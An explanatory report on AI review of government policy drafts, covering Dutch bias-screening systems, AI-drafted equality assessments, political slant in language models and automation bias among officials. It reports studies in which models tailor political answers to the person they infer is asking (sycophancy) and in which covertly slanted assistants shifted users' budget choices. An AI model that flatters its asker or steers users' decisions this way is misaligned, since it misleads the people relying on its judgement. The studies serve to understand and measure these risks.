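With the simple prompt, Gemini found 91% of the biased sentences, but only 52% of its flags were correct. MARS-Gov raised that share to 87% and still found 90% of the biased sentences. Much of the gain came from better instructions and the legal guidance, which a ministry could put into a single prompt. Splitting the work among jurors and a judge added about the last seven points.

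That part of the comparison is fairly convincing because the model and the sentences were the same. The comparison with BERTje is less convincing. BERTje's F1 matches de Swart and colleagues' figure to three decimals, so Miao and colleagues may have copied it. But they list a recall of 78%, while the earlier error analysis implies 63%. If BERTje's F1 on biased sentences is about 0.69, MARS-Gov's lead is larger than the table shows.

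The scores for new terms have a similar problem. When Miao and colleagues replaced loaded words in the test sentences with unfamiliar expressions, MARS-Gov's F1 fell only slightly, to 0.853. They report a score of 0.554 for BERTje on this test, exactly what it scored on de Swart and colleagues' test, which used different sentences.

The false-flag rate of 2.5% also looks too low. With a precision of 87% and a recall of 90%, it is possible only if about 15% of the test sentences were biased. If 25% were, as in the whole dataset, the rate would be nearly 5%. In a policy paper with 1,000 sentences, 10 of them biased, MARS-Gov would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 25 others at the lower rate, or 47 at the higher one. There might be fewer false flags in practice, because every sentence in the dataset contains a sensitive term and most sentences in a policy paper do not.

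To test the Scout, the researchers removed one of the nine jurors at a time, along with its word list, and checked whether the system could identify the missing group. Its best guess was right in 85% of cases. Creating a temporary juror raised the average F1 on these sentences from 0.807 to 0.875. This is good evidence that the system can identify groups outside a fixed list. However, the test may have been easier than a new problem would be, because the guidance collection contains notes on all the dataset's categories and the paper does not mention removing those for the missing group.

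Miao and colleagues tested 18 models, all of them now old. MARS-Gov improved the F1 of every one, but the weaker models still scored below BERTje's 0.812. Newer models such as GPT-6 might do much better with a simple prompt, in which case the jurors would add less. The full system averaged 12 model calls and 19 seconds per sentence, and cost $7.35 per 1,000 sentences. The simple prompt took under two seconds per sentence and cost $0.85 per 1,000. Even the higher price is small compared with the cost of the time officials would spend checking flags.

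### Rewriting a flagged sentence

MARS-Gov also proposes a new version of each sentence it flags as biased. It is prompted to make the smallest possible edit and to leave names, dates, obligations and eligibility criteria unchanged unless removing the biased wording requires changing them. The system then checks the new sentence for bias. It cleared 95% of the rewrites of correctly flagged sentences, but this is weak evidence of quality because the same system wrote and checked them. The researchers tested whether each rewrite kept the original meaning by comparing numerical representations of the two sentences. That method can miss a small change with legal consequences, such as "must" becoming "may".

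One of their examples shows how a rewrite can alter policy. The original sentence calls for stricter home visits to single mothers with a migration background in the Schilderswijk, a district of The Hague, to prevent benefit fraud. The stated reason is that this group has historically lacked administrative insight. The rewrite keeps the aim but selects households by "objective risk indicators". That may well be a better policy, but inspectors would visit different homes, and an official who accepted the rewrite as a language edit would change the policy without anyone having decided to.

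Miao and colleagues warn that someone could use the tool to clean up the language of a discriminatory policy without changing the policy itself. They want qualified people to review every suggestion, and they want the original text kept on record. They also advise against using the tool in fully automated government decisions. A version for another country would need that country's laws and guidance, because a translated prompt could produce justifications that sound right but rest on the wrong rules.

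### Who decides what counts as bias

The main objection to such tools is that people disagree about what "biased" means, and a tool that returns yes or no has to pick one definition. For example, *Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021), a study of 6.7 million US court documents, found a slight bias against women when it used a standard list of employment words, but a slight bias against men when it used only part of that list. Neither result was statistically significant, but a user who saw only one would not have known that it depended on the choice of words.

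The choice is also political. An anti-discrimination agenda published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service, commits the education ministry to inclusive language and an "intersectional" approach, which considers how different kinds of inequality reinforce each other. MPs from the centre-right VVD asked why the minister had made this sociological theory a basis for policy, according to a parliamentary paper from the same service. They might ask the same about a word list that the ministry helped to develop. De Swart and colleagues consider their dependence on such a list a relatively minor limitation. That may be true when the list is used to find sentences to study, but a sentence containing a prohibited term is biased by definition, so whoever writes the list decides those cases in advance.

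MARS-Gov partly addresses this concern because it records each juror's report, the guidance it used and the judge's reasons. An official could see that only the migration juror flagged the sentence about newcomers, read why, and disagree. Miao and colleagues also want the word lists and criteria to be public, dated and open to revision by affected communities and legal experts.

This is more open than a bare label, but the jurors' views are less varied than one would expect from their number. Every juror looks for harm to its own group, and none is assigned to argue that a phrase is accurate or that the alternative is less clear. The prompts also build in some disputed choices. In education and youth policy, for example, the Scout is instructed to treat "parents" as a possible sign of a social group, although this was a word on which the human annotators disagreed. The judge still reduces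 all the reports to yes or no. For a sentence like the one about newcomers, an office would learn more from the reports themselves, with a note that experts disagree about such wording.

### Use by Dutch ministries

No Dutch ministry is publicly known to screen draft policy with either system. Anyone can download de Swart and colleagues' dataset and fine-tuned model, so individual officials may have tried them.

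The closest official uses involve other kinds of text. The Algorithm Register's *Module to screen for language bias* describes a tool from the Dutch research organisation TNO that has helped improve a national list of job skills since September 2025. Despite the tool's name, its technical description mentions only measuring sentence complexity. Experts must review the tool's output before it enters the list. The province of Flevoland has used Textmetrics, a commercial product, to check the wording of job adverts since 2021, according to the register's *textmetrics* entry. The writer decides which suggestions to accept.

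The register is incomplete, so a ministry could be using a screening tool that is not listed there. In an answer to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, a minister explained that government bodies need not register experiments that have no impact on citizens or businesses, or systems whose impact is mainly indirect. A tool that suggests wording to a drafter could fall into either group.

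Officials may also care less about biased wording than the people who would introduce a screen for it. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026) reports that when Amsterdam was deciding how to compare models for city staff, six of the seven experts who answered its questionnaire gave inclusion the highest possible rating. The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered a similar survey rated inclusion substantially lower, and cared most about quality and factual accuracy. Staff with those priorities might dismiss flags about wording, especially if many were wrong.

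For now, the official checks rely on people. Drafters of Dutch laws follow a guide to constitutional review that includes the ban on discrimination in Article 1 of the constitution, and ministries have been working on a similar guide for other policy (Officiële Bekendmakingen). A minister's letter of May 2026 describes a separate discrimination test that government bodies can work through with a human facilitator (Officiële Bekendmakingen).

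## Unequal effects of a policy and the political slant of the model

The Dutch systems check only wording, so they can miss a rule with an unequal effect. Suppose a new benefit is open only to people who have worked for 24 months without a break, a condition that 80% of men and 60% of women meet. Women then qualify at three-quarters the rate of men. The rule names no group and contains no loaded term, so it is not biased under the Dutch researchers' definition.

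Nobody can work out the figure of 0.75 from the text of the rule. A model may well flag that the rule might exclude more women than men, because it was trained on a great deal of text about women leaving work to care for children. But checking this requires employment records, and if they showed that 80% of both sexes qualified, the concern would be wrong.

The ministry also needs data to compare remedies. Suppose it considers accepting any 24 months of work within three years, and the records show that 88% of men and 80% of women would then qualify. The ratio of women's to men's qualifying rates would rise from 0.75 to 0.91, but the benefit would cost more because more people would receive it. Officials must also take care in describing the gap. The original rule excludes 40% of women and 20% of men. Saying that it excludes women at twice the rate of men sounds worse than giving a ratio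 of 0.75, although both figures come from the same data.

An unequal effect is not always unlawful. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) explains that US law calls it "disparate impact" when a neutral rule affects groups differently without a sound justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a power company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded a disproportionate number of Black employees. The company lost in the Supreme Court because it did not show that the diploma was relevant to the job. In the benefit example, the ministry would have to explain why the 24 months must be unbroken, and the draft might not give the reason.

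### How governments test for unequal effects

In Great Britain, the public sector equality duty requires public bodies to consider unequal effects before they make a decision. According to the UK Government's *Public Sector Equality Duty* (2023), they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers eight characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. A minister may still adopt a policy that disadvantages some people, provided it is lawful and the minister has properly considered the effect.

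Officials start by identifying the people a decision will affect and looking for data on them. If the data are missing, officials have to fill the gap rather than just note it, though the effort should be in proportion to what is at stake. They then check whether any effect is unlawful or unequal, look for ways to reduce it and record their reasoning.

The guidance gives the example of a transport operator that considered reducing its Sunday services and found that this would particularly affect black and Christian people who attend religious services. A timetable contains no information about race or religion, so the operator had to know who travels on Sundays. In another example, a council that planned to close libraries surveyed the users of one of them and compared their ethnicity with that of library users across the area and of the local population. The share of Asian users differed,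 but the council decided to go ahead with closure after weighing all the other factors. A court rejected a challenge because the council had considered the effect on Asian users.

The decision-maker can't delegate the duty. A minister who takes a decision has to see the assessment, so if officials use a model to summarise it, they need to check that the summary includes every affected group. Some effects appear only after a policy starts, so the equality regulator's ten-step guide includes collecting evidence of the actual impact, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog issues guides on considering equality in policy making*.

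Canada's federal government uses Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus), a process in which officials ask whom an issue affects, how a policy could meet those people's needs and what might stop them from benefiting. The "plus" covers factors other than sex and gender, such as age, disability, language and whether people live in a rural area. The Privy Council Office (2023), which supports the prime minister and cabinet, links its own GBA Plus policy to the requirements for memoranda to cabinet, the documents in which ministers propose policies.

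The Government of Canada's *What is Gender-based Analysis Plus* reports that men account for nearly a third of hip fractures related to osteoporosis, although many people think of it as a disease of older women. A model trained on text that reflects this assumption could repeat it when assessing a health policy.

Such an analysis does not guarantee a fairer policy. In 2022, Canada's Auditor General found that the government did not know whether GBA Plus was improving outcomes, according to the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Follow-up study of gender based plus analysis in the Government of Canada*. Most departments cited data availability as a difficulty. A model can write the assessment faster, but it can't supply the missing data.

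### Equality assessments drafted by AI

Gannawarra, a small rural council in Victoria, Australia, uses AI to draft gender impact assessments. State law requires councils to carry out these assessments when they develop or review policies, programmes and services. Staff give the AI tool a standard template, a collection of local data and research, a prepared prompt and information about the policy. The tool produces an assessment in 10 to 20 seconds, which used to take hours or days.

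The council has used the method for its 2025–2029 plan, its community engagement strategy and its library services, according to *From Compliance to Insight*, an awards write-up from Victoria's association of councils (MAV). The write-up praises the quality of the assessments but gives no measure of their accuracy and no example of a policy that changed because of an assessment. Supplying local data is a sensible precaution, but it helps only if the data include the relevant figures. The tool would need data on breaks in employment to assess the 24-month rule, and without them it could still produce a convincing but unsupported paragraph about women's careers.

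Public bodies across the UK also use AI to produce equality assessments, according to The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis*. The institute, which sells training to such bodies, warns that an assessment with undetected errors may not satisfy the equality duty. This is plausible because the law requires the decision-maker to consider a policy's real effects, not just to have a document. But the institute cites no court ruling on an AI-drafted assessment, and its error rates come from other tasks. For example, it reports that specialist legal tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

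Nobody seems to have published a trial that measured the accuracy of AI-drafted equality assessments. Researchers could run one with old policies whose effects are now known. They would give a model only the information officials had before the decision, then calculate its precision and recall by comparing the effects it predicted with those that later monitoring found. The policies would have to be obscure enough that the model had not learned their effects in training.

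Research on a different task suggests that giving a model relevant figures can reduce bias. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models of its time for advice about named people, such as how much to offer for someone's bicycle or what starting salary to propose. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 answers from their main model. The advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women. Adding a description of the item or person sometimes narrowed the gaps and sometimes widened them, but adding a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value, removed them in most scenarios. Although the models are old and the advice concerned individuals rather than policies, an office would be wise to put the actual figures into the prompt, because a model without them may rely on stereotypes.

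### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

A model may also have a slant, a consistent lean in its judgements towards one political or social view. Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for slant with EuroParlVote, a dataset that links about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to the speakers' votes. They gave five models a debate topic and one speech, and told them to vote for or against the proposal as the member who gave the speech. The test used 1,548 speeches, half by members who had voted in favour.

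The table shows the percentage of votes that each model predicted correctly when the prompt did not name the speaker's political group.

| Political group | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mistral Large | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (far left) | 75 | 68 | 66 | 70 | 47 |
| Greens | 66 | 65 | 62 | 65 | 61 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 88 | 76 | 74 | 80 | 89 |
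| Renew (liberal centre) | 88 | 81 | 86 | 83 | 86 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 83 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 84 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 54 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 86 | 80 | 72 | 79 | 60 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models predict centrist groups best. Four of the five models predicted Renew best, but GPT-4o and Gemini were almost as accurate on the far right. All five predicted the far right better than the far left, and four did worst on the Greens.

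These scores measure how well a model infers a vote from a speech, so they are only indirect evidence of its own slant. GPT-4o misread some speeches, predicting a vote in favour because the speaker mentioned climate policy or human rights, even when the speaker was criticising the proposal. It also took sarcasm literally. The low scores for the Greens may partly reflect speeches in which they called a climate proposal too weak, though the researchers did not test this. The researchers suggest that votes may be easier to predict from far-right speeches because those speeches are more direct.

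Naming the speaker's group often improved accuracy. Gemini's accuracy on the Conservatives and Reformists rose from 76% to 87%, which suggests that part of the problem was missing information. The gender given in the prompt also affected some models' accuracy. Mistral Large predicted 78% of votes correctly when the prompt described every member as a man and 71% when it described every member as a woman, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

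All five models are now old, but a ministry that asks a newer model how different parties will react to a draft should still check whether the model is less accurate for some parties than for others.

### Questionnaires and concrete decisions

The usual way to measure slant is to give a model a political questionnaire and compare its answers with those of parties or voters. Most models score left of centre. Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on how well such a score predicts a model's behaviour in other tasks.

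*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares language models' answers to a political questionnaire with their votes on real Swiss referendums. In the questionnaire, 66 models answered questions from a voting-advice service that 184 members of parliament had also answered. The models generally agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Nine leading models also voted yes or no on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, based on the summary in the official voters' booklet. Eight gave enough answers to analyse, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time.

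On the questionnaire, the eight models' answers agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side its answers would favour in the referendums.

Grok voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This tendency could matter in a review because every draft proposes a change. A model biased against change might list more risks in a new rule than in the one it replaces, whichever party wrote the new rule.

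The language of the question also affected the answers. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the proposals. An office that publishes drafts in several languages could run the review in each and compare the flags.

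The study tested only eight models, and they may have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision on 47 of 48 proposals. Barmettler argues that memory would not explain the move towards the centre, but it could if centrist parties were usually on the winning side. Models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, but the two models whose figures the paper gives had only eight such votes each. The contrast between abstract questions and concrete decisions is also less sharp than the title suggests, because the questionnaire also asked about specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and included arguments for and against them.

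Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that a model's answers depend heavily on who seems to be asking. From a large set of US surveys, they took the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most and put them to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how often the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

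| What the prompt said about the asker | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. They therefore think that questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts to the person it infers is asking. They acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour may not reflect how it produces answers, but the shift in the answers was large for all six models. They also accept that the models do lean left under ordinary prompts.

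A ministry's prompt often describes the office and its purpose, and these findings suggest that this description could change the review. An official could test this by running the same draft with two different descriptions and comparing what the model flags. *Templated or fully synthetic?*, a paper from August 2026, deals with the related question of how prompt construction affects measurements of a model's political stance.

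### An experiment with slanted assistants

A slant matters more if it changes what people decide. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each person used a randomly assigned version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants were not told that the model might be slanted.

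In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, received the model's comments, discussed them with it and submitted a final budget. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's party.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
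|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget towards the model's priorities. This figure compares each person's first and last proposals, so it includes any change that a neutral model would also have caused. The difference from people who used the neutral model was statistically significant for education in both groups, for veterans among Democrats and for public safety among Republicans. The other four differences could have been due to chance.

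In the other task, participants gave their opinions on little-known topics before and after asking the model about them. One topic was covenant marriage, a form of marriage in some US states that is harder to end than an ordinary one. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger shift towards support were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative model as for those who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, probably because the neutral one had already moved people in a liberal direction. Yet the neutral model had seemed balanced in a political questionnaire, where it declined to take a position on 76% of the questions.

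About 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised the slant, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them from its influence. Nobody received a warning beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would help.

People who said they knew more than average about AI moved less in a few comparisons, most clearly among Democrats discussing conservative topics. The researchers suggest that education about AI might reduce the effect of slant. The evidence for this is weak because participants rated their own knowledge, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The researchers also treated knowledge as a control variable, which can show whether knowledgeable people moved differently overall but does not directly test whether the slant affected them less.

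The slanted and neutral models used similar persuasion techniques in the budget task but emphasised different considerations. The conservative model's responses focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model's focused on an equitable society and vulnerable residents. An official may find this kind of slant hard to correct, because each consideration can be reasonable on its own.

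Officials might be harder to influence than these participants, since they usually know the subject and have colleagues who read the same draft. The researchers also deliberately made their models strongly partisan and measured only the immediate effect. But a review tool may influence many drafts, so even a much smaller effect could matter.

### How slant could enter a review

A tool that checks drafts can favour one side without giving a political opinion. One model might flag the 24-month rule as unfair to women. Another might not flag that problem, but flag the extra cost if a later draft removed the rule. Both flags could be accurate, so precision would not reveal the slant.

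Errors that a tool fails to flag are harder to notice. Suppose a tool finds 45 of 50 errors in bills from left-wing parties and 35 of 50 in bills from right-wing parties. Its overall recall is 80%, but it misses 15 errors in right-wing parties' bills and five in left-wing parties' bills. An office would discover this difference only if it calculated recall separately for each side.

A suggested rewrite can introduce slant through its wording. A model asked to explain the purpose of the 24-month rule might write that it "rewards steady work" or that it "limits access for people with caring duties". Either phrase could influence how a minister reads the draft. A rewrite can also change the policy itself, as in the Dutch example, where inspectors would have visited different homes. Sometimes the slant comes from the office's own instructions, such as the deregulatory instructions at the US housing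 department, HUD.

Researchers do not seem to have tested any of these effects directly in the review of drafts. Fisher and colleagues come closest on wording, because their models influenced people while emphasising different considerations, but the participants were discussing a budget rather than judging edits to a text. The Swiss and American studies measured the positions models took when asked, and these may not predict what the models flag in a draft. Miao and colleagues did not check the rewrites from their jury system for political slant.

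A direct test could use pairs of drafts that differ only in their politics. For example, one draft might subsidise heat pumps and the other diesel tractors, with the same missing definition and conflicting deadlines in both. If a model found these errors more often in one kind of draft across many pairs, it would be treating the two sides differently. To test rewrites, supporters of different parties could judge the new wording without knowing which model wrote it.

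The same method would work for unequal effects. Researchers could give a model the benefit rule with figures showing that 80% of men and 60% of women qualify, then again with the figures reversed. If the model flagged only the first version, its output would reflect a slant about which group needs protection.

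## Experiments on whether officials follow AI advice

An official who reviews a draft with a tool may find more errors than she would alone, or fewer. Suppose she finds 60% of the errors by reading the draft, and the tool flags 50%. If the two searches are independent, the tool flags half of the 40% she misses, so together they find 80%. If she stops reading the draft and checks only the flags, she finds at most 50%, less than she found without the tool.

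Independent here means that the tool is as likely to flag an error she would miss as one she would find. In practice, both may find the obvious errors, such as a reference to a section that does not exist. If she would find everything the tool flags, the tool adds nothing and the total stays at 60%. If it flags every error she misses, together they find them all. An office therefore needs to know which errors a tool finds, as well as how many.

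The official can read somewhat less carefully and still find more errors with the tool than without it. The total falls to 60%, the share she finds without the tool, only if her own reading catches no more than 20% of the errors. Her reading also adds less as tools improve. With a tool that flags 90% of errors, independent reading raises the total to 96%, while checking only the flags finds up to 90%.

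How people actually divide the work is a question for experiments. Most of them have used much simpler tasks than reviewing a draft.

### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which had 9,000 adult participants in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the UK. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised for five rounds with feedback, then played ten more with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

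Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How likely they were to switch after AI advice depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

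The curve shows how readily people followed the AI, not how often it misled them, because switching was a good decision when the advice was right. The curve is also less certain at its upper end, since few participants probably had a very strong background. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Participants also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. With that description, they followed a human analyst slightly more than an AI, but they followed the AI more when told the adviser was still in testing. Staff will probably accept more of a review tool's flags, including wrong ones, if their ministry introduces it as thoroughly tested.

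*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last two rows of the table cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
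|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the better measure of automation bias, because the row above it appears to include rounds where the AI was right. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the matched public. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made hardly any difference to the public.

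West Point teaches its cadets about AI and making decisions under pressure, which may explain the result, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. The public scored 52% in practice, close to what guessing would produce, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex and background in AI. However, the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became common in between. Adjusting for background may not fully remove the effect of that change.

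Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust was far more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates the distrust. It appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was correct in only about half of those. If all of these were real rejections, cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes rounds in which the person had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

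A more serious limitation for reviewing drafts is that participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment therefore could not show whether people overlook a problem when the AI does not mention it. Officials make this error when they stop reading the draft and check only what the AI flags.

### Police officers, forecasters and online workers

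Selten (2021) ran a survey experiment in which 124 street-level police officers, who make government decisions every day, received advice from a mock algorithm. The officers showed no sign of automation bias, though a sample of this size could miss a modest effect. They did seem prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits their existing beliefs.

In experiments on judging teachers' performance, Dutch participants gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

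The same habit could distort a review even if the tool were perfectly accurate. An official who thinks a benefit is too generous might accept a flag about a loophole for fraud and dismiss one about people the rule excludes. Having two officials with different views judge the same flags would expose some of this distortion, but it would take more staff time.

Experienced people can also trust an algorithm too little. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people generally gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The study predates today's language models, so the professionals doubted a different technology, but rejecting good advice does the same harm. If the official in the opening example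 reads the whole draft but rejects half of the correct flags on errors she missed, the total falls from 80% to 70%.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias, one of them twice, and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks where workers earn more by working faster. All four that found no bias gave experts a task suited to their work. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found a much weaker bias.

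This is encouraging for drafting offices, since legislative drafters are experts doing their own job. But the comparison draws on a handful of studies that differed in many ways, so it can't isolate the cause. Experts can also have the same incentives as online workers. A drafter with three bills due the next morning saves time by accepting a plausible flag and moving on.

### When correcting the AI takes more work

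*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants as evidence of automation bias. It reports that people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, but the experiment's full results are more mixed.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen these figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

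To reject an AI suggestion, half of the participants only had to mark it as incorrect. The others also had to enter the correct figure, which made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the group without the extra step, but this small difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Neither group did very well, since rejecting every suggestion would have given 57% accuracy.

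The result suggests that an office should consider whether accepting or rejecting a flag takes more work. If an official can accept a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, she will probably accept more wrong flags. When deletion is the default, as in a review at HUD, the US housing department, the extra work falls on anyone who wants to keep a rule. Asking officials for a one-line reason for either decision would keep a record without favouring acceptance.

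The kind of error made a much bigger difference than the extra step.

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A copying error, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A figure for the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% |
| A figure that did not meet the definitions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen. In another case, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't understand the distinction between two ways of counting emissions, and only 21% judged it correctly. In a draft policy, a wrong section number resembles a copying error, while a clause that conflicts with a statutory definition resembles the figure that only 31% caught. Drafters would probably do better on the second kind of error, because they know the law better than online workers know emissions accounting, but the experiment can't show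 how much better.

Participants with a more negative view of AI caught more of the incorrect suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct ones. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which 1,230 of the participants completed. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may differ in other ways, so making staff more suspicious of AI would not necessarily make them better reviewers.

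Participants who saw three correct suggestions at the start treated the remaining seven the same way as those who first saw three wrong ones. But in other research, cited by Bengio and colleagues, early experience of a system strongly shaped how people used it later. Three suggestions may be too few to form a lasting opinion, whereas an official might use the same tool for months.

### Judging comments on a text

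In the aircraft and emissions experiments, every decision concerned one suggestion with a known answer. Reviewing a text is different. Suppose that a draft on school transport defines a child as someone under 16, but a later section gives free travel to "children aged 17 and under". A tool flags the conflict and proposes changing the later section to match the definition. The draft also relies on a repealed Act, which the tool does not flag. The official then has to decide four things:

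- whether both passages are really in the draft
- whether they conflict
- whether the proposed wording does what the ministry wants
- whether anything else is wrong with the draft.

The official can answer the first two correctly and still make the draft worse. If the ministry meant to include 16- and 17-year-olds, accepting the proposed wording would take away their free travel. Her acceptance would still count as a success in an experiment that recorded only whether she accepted a correct flag. If the software asks her to accept or reject each flag and then shows that she has finished, it also never prompts her to look for the repealed Act.

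An official reviewing a draft policy has more time than someone with ten seconds to identify an aircraft, and she can consult colleagues or look up the law. But she doesn't know how many errors the draft contains, so she can't tell from the AI's flags when her review is complete.

An AI comment can also influence an official's view of the policy. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with help from a chatbot. The opinions they expressed in their texts, and the ones they held themselves, moved towards those in the chatbot's suggestions, much as biased assistants shifted people's budgets in the American experiment. A suggested rewrite of a policy's aims might have that effect, but a note about a wrong section number is unlikely to.

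Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot to identify any errors in the text of *The future of Generative AI in policy work*. It identified none, though it suggested simpler language in places. The published version still says that the study was conducted "in accordance a methodology" and that there is a need "to ensure GenAI adoption of mitigates the risks" to control over data. The mistakes may have entered the text after the check, and an outside expert who reviewed the document did not catch them either. One check by an older tool does not measure accuracy, but it illustrates that a report of no errors is weak evidence that a text has none.

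None of these experiments asked officials to review a policy draft. A trial that did would have to count the errors in the final text, both those left from the draft and any the official added by accepting a wrong flag or a bad rewrite.

### What officials report

The document that Copilot checked was a study of officials. Hart and colleagues interviewed 37 senior public servants from 22 Australian federal, state and territory agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. Their opinions of AI ranged from enthusiasm to a belief that it was overhyped, but they widely agreed that its use in policy work needs adequate human oversight. Their caution came partly from Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Agencies mostly used AI for internal work and avoided using it to deal directly with the public.

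Oversight is hard to provide even when people agree it is necessary. Some interviewees said senior colleagues were reluctant to use AI because they did not understand it well enough to oversee it. Staff were also learning to use free tools on their own devices, which sometimes led them to use AI at work in ways the agency had not authorised or had even prohibited. A manager who does not know that a tool was involved can't ask whether someone read the whole draft or just the flagged passages.

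These opinions come from people the researchers chose partly for their knowledge of AI in policy work. They show that senior officials are aware of the risk, but not how often staff accept a wrong suggestion. Senior officials' awareness may also have little effect on an analyst with a deadline.

UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* explains that human checks on AI output can fail, for example when the checker lacks enough time, relevant expertise or the authority to challenge it. The service wrote the toolkit while introducing Assist, an AI tool for government communicators. In one scenario, an analyst who knows little about a new policy uses AI to prepare an urgent briefing. She looks quickly for obvious errors but does not compare the text with official sources, and colleagues start citing it before anyone discovers that it is inaccurate. In another,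 a hiring manager accepts an AI's scores partly because she assumes that her organisation would not supply an unreliable tool.

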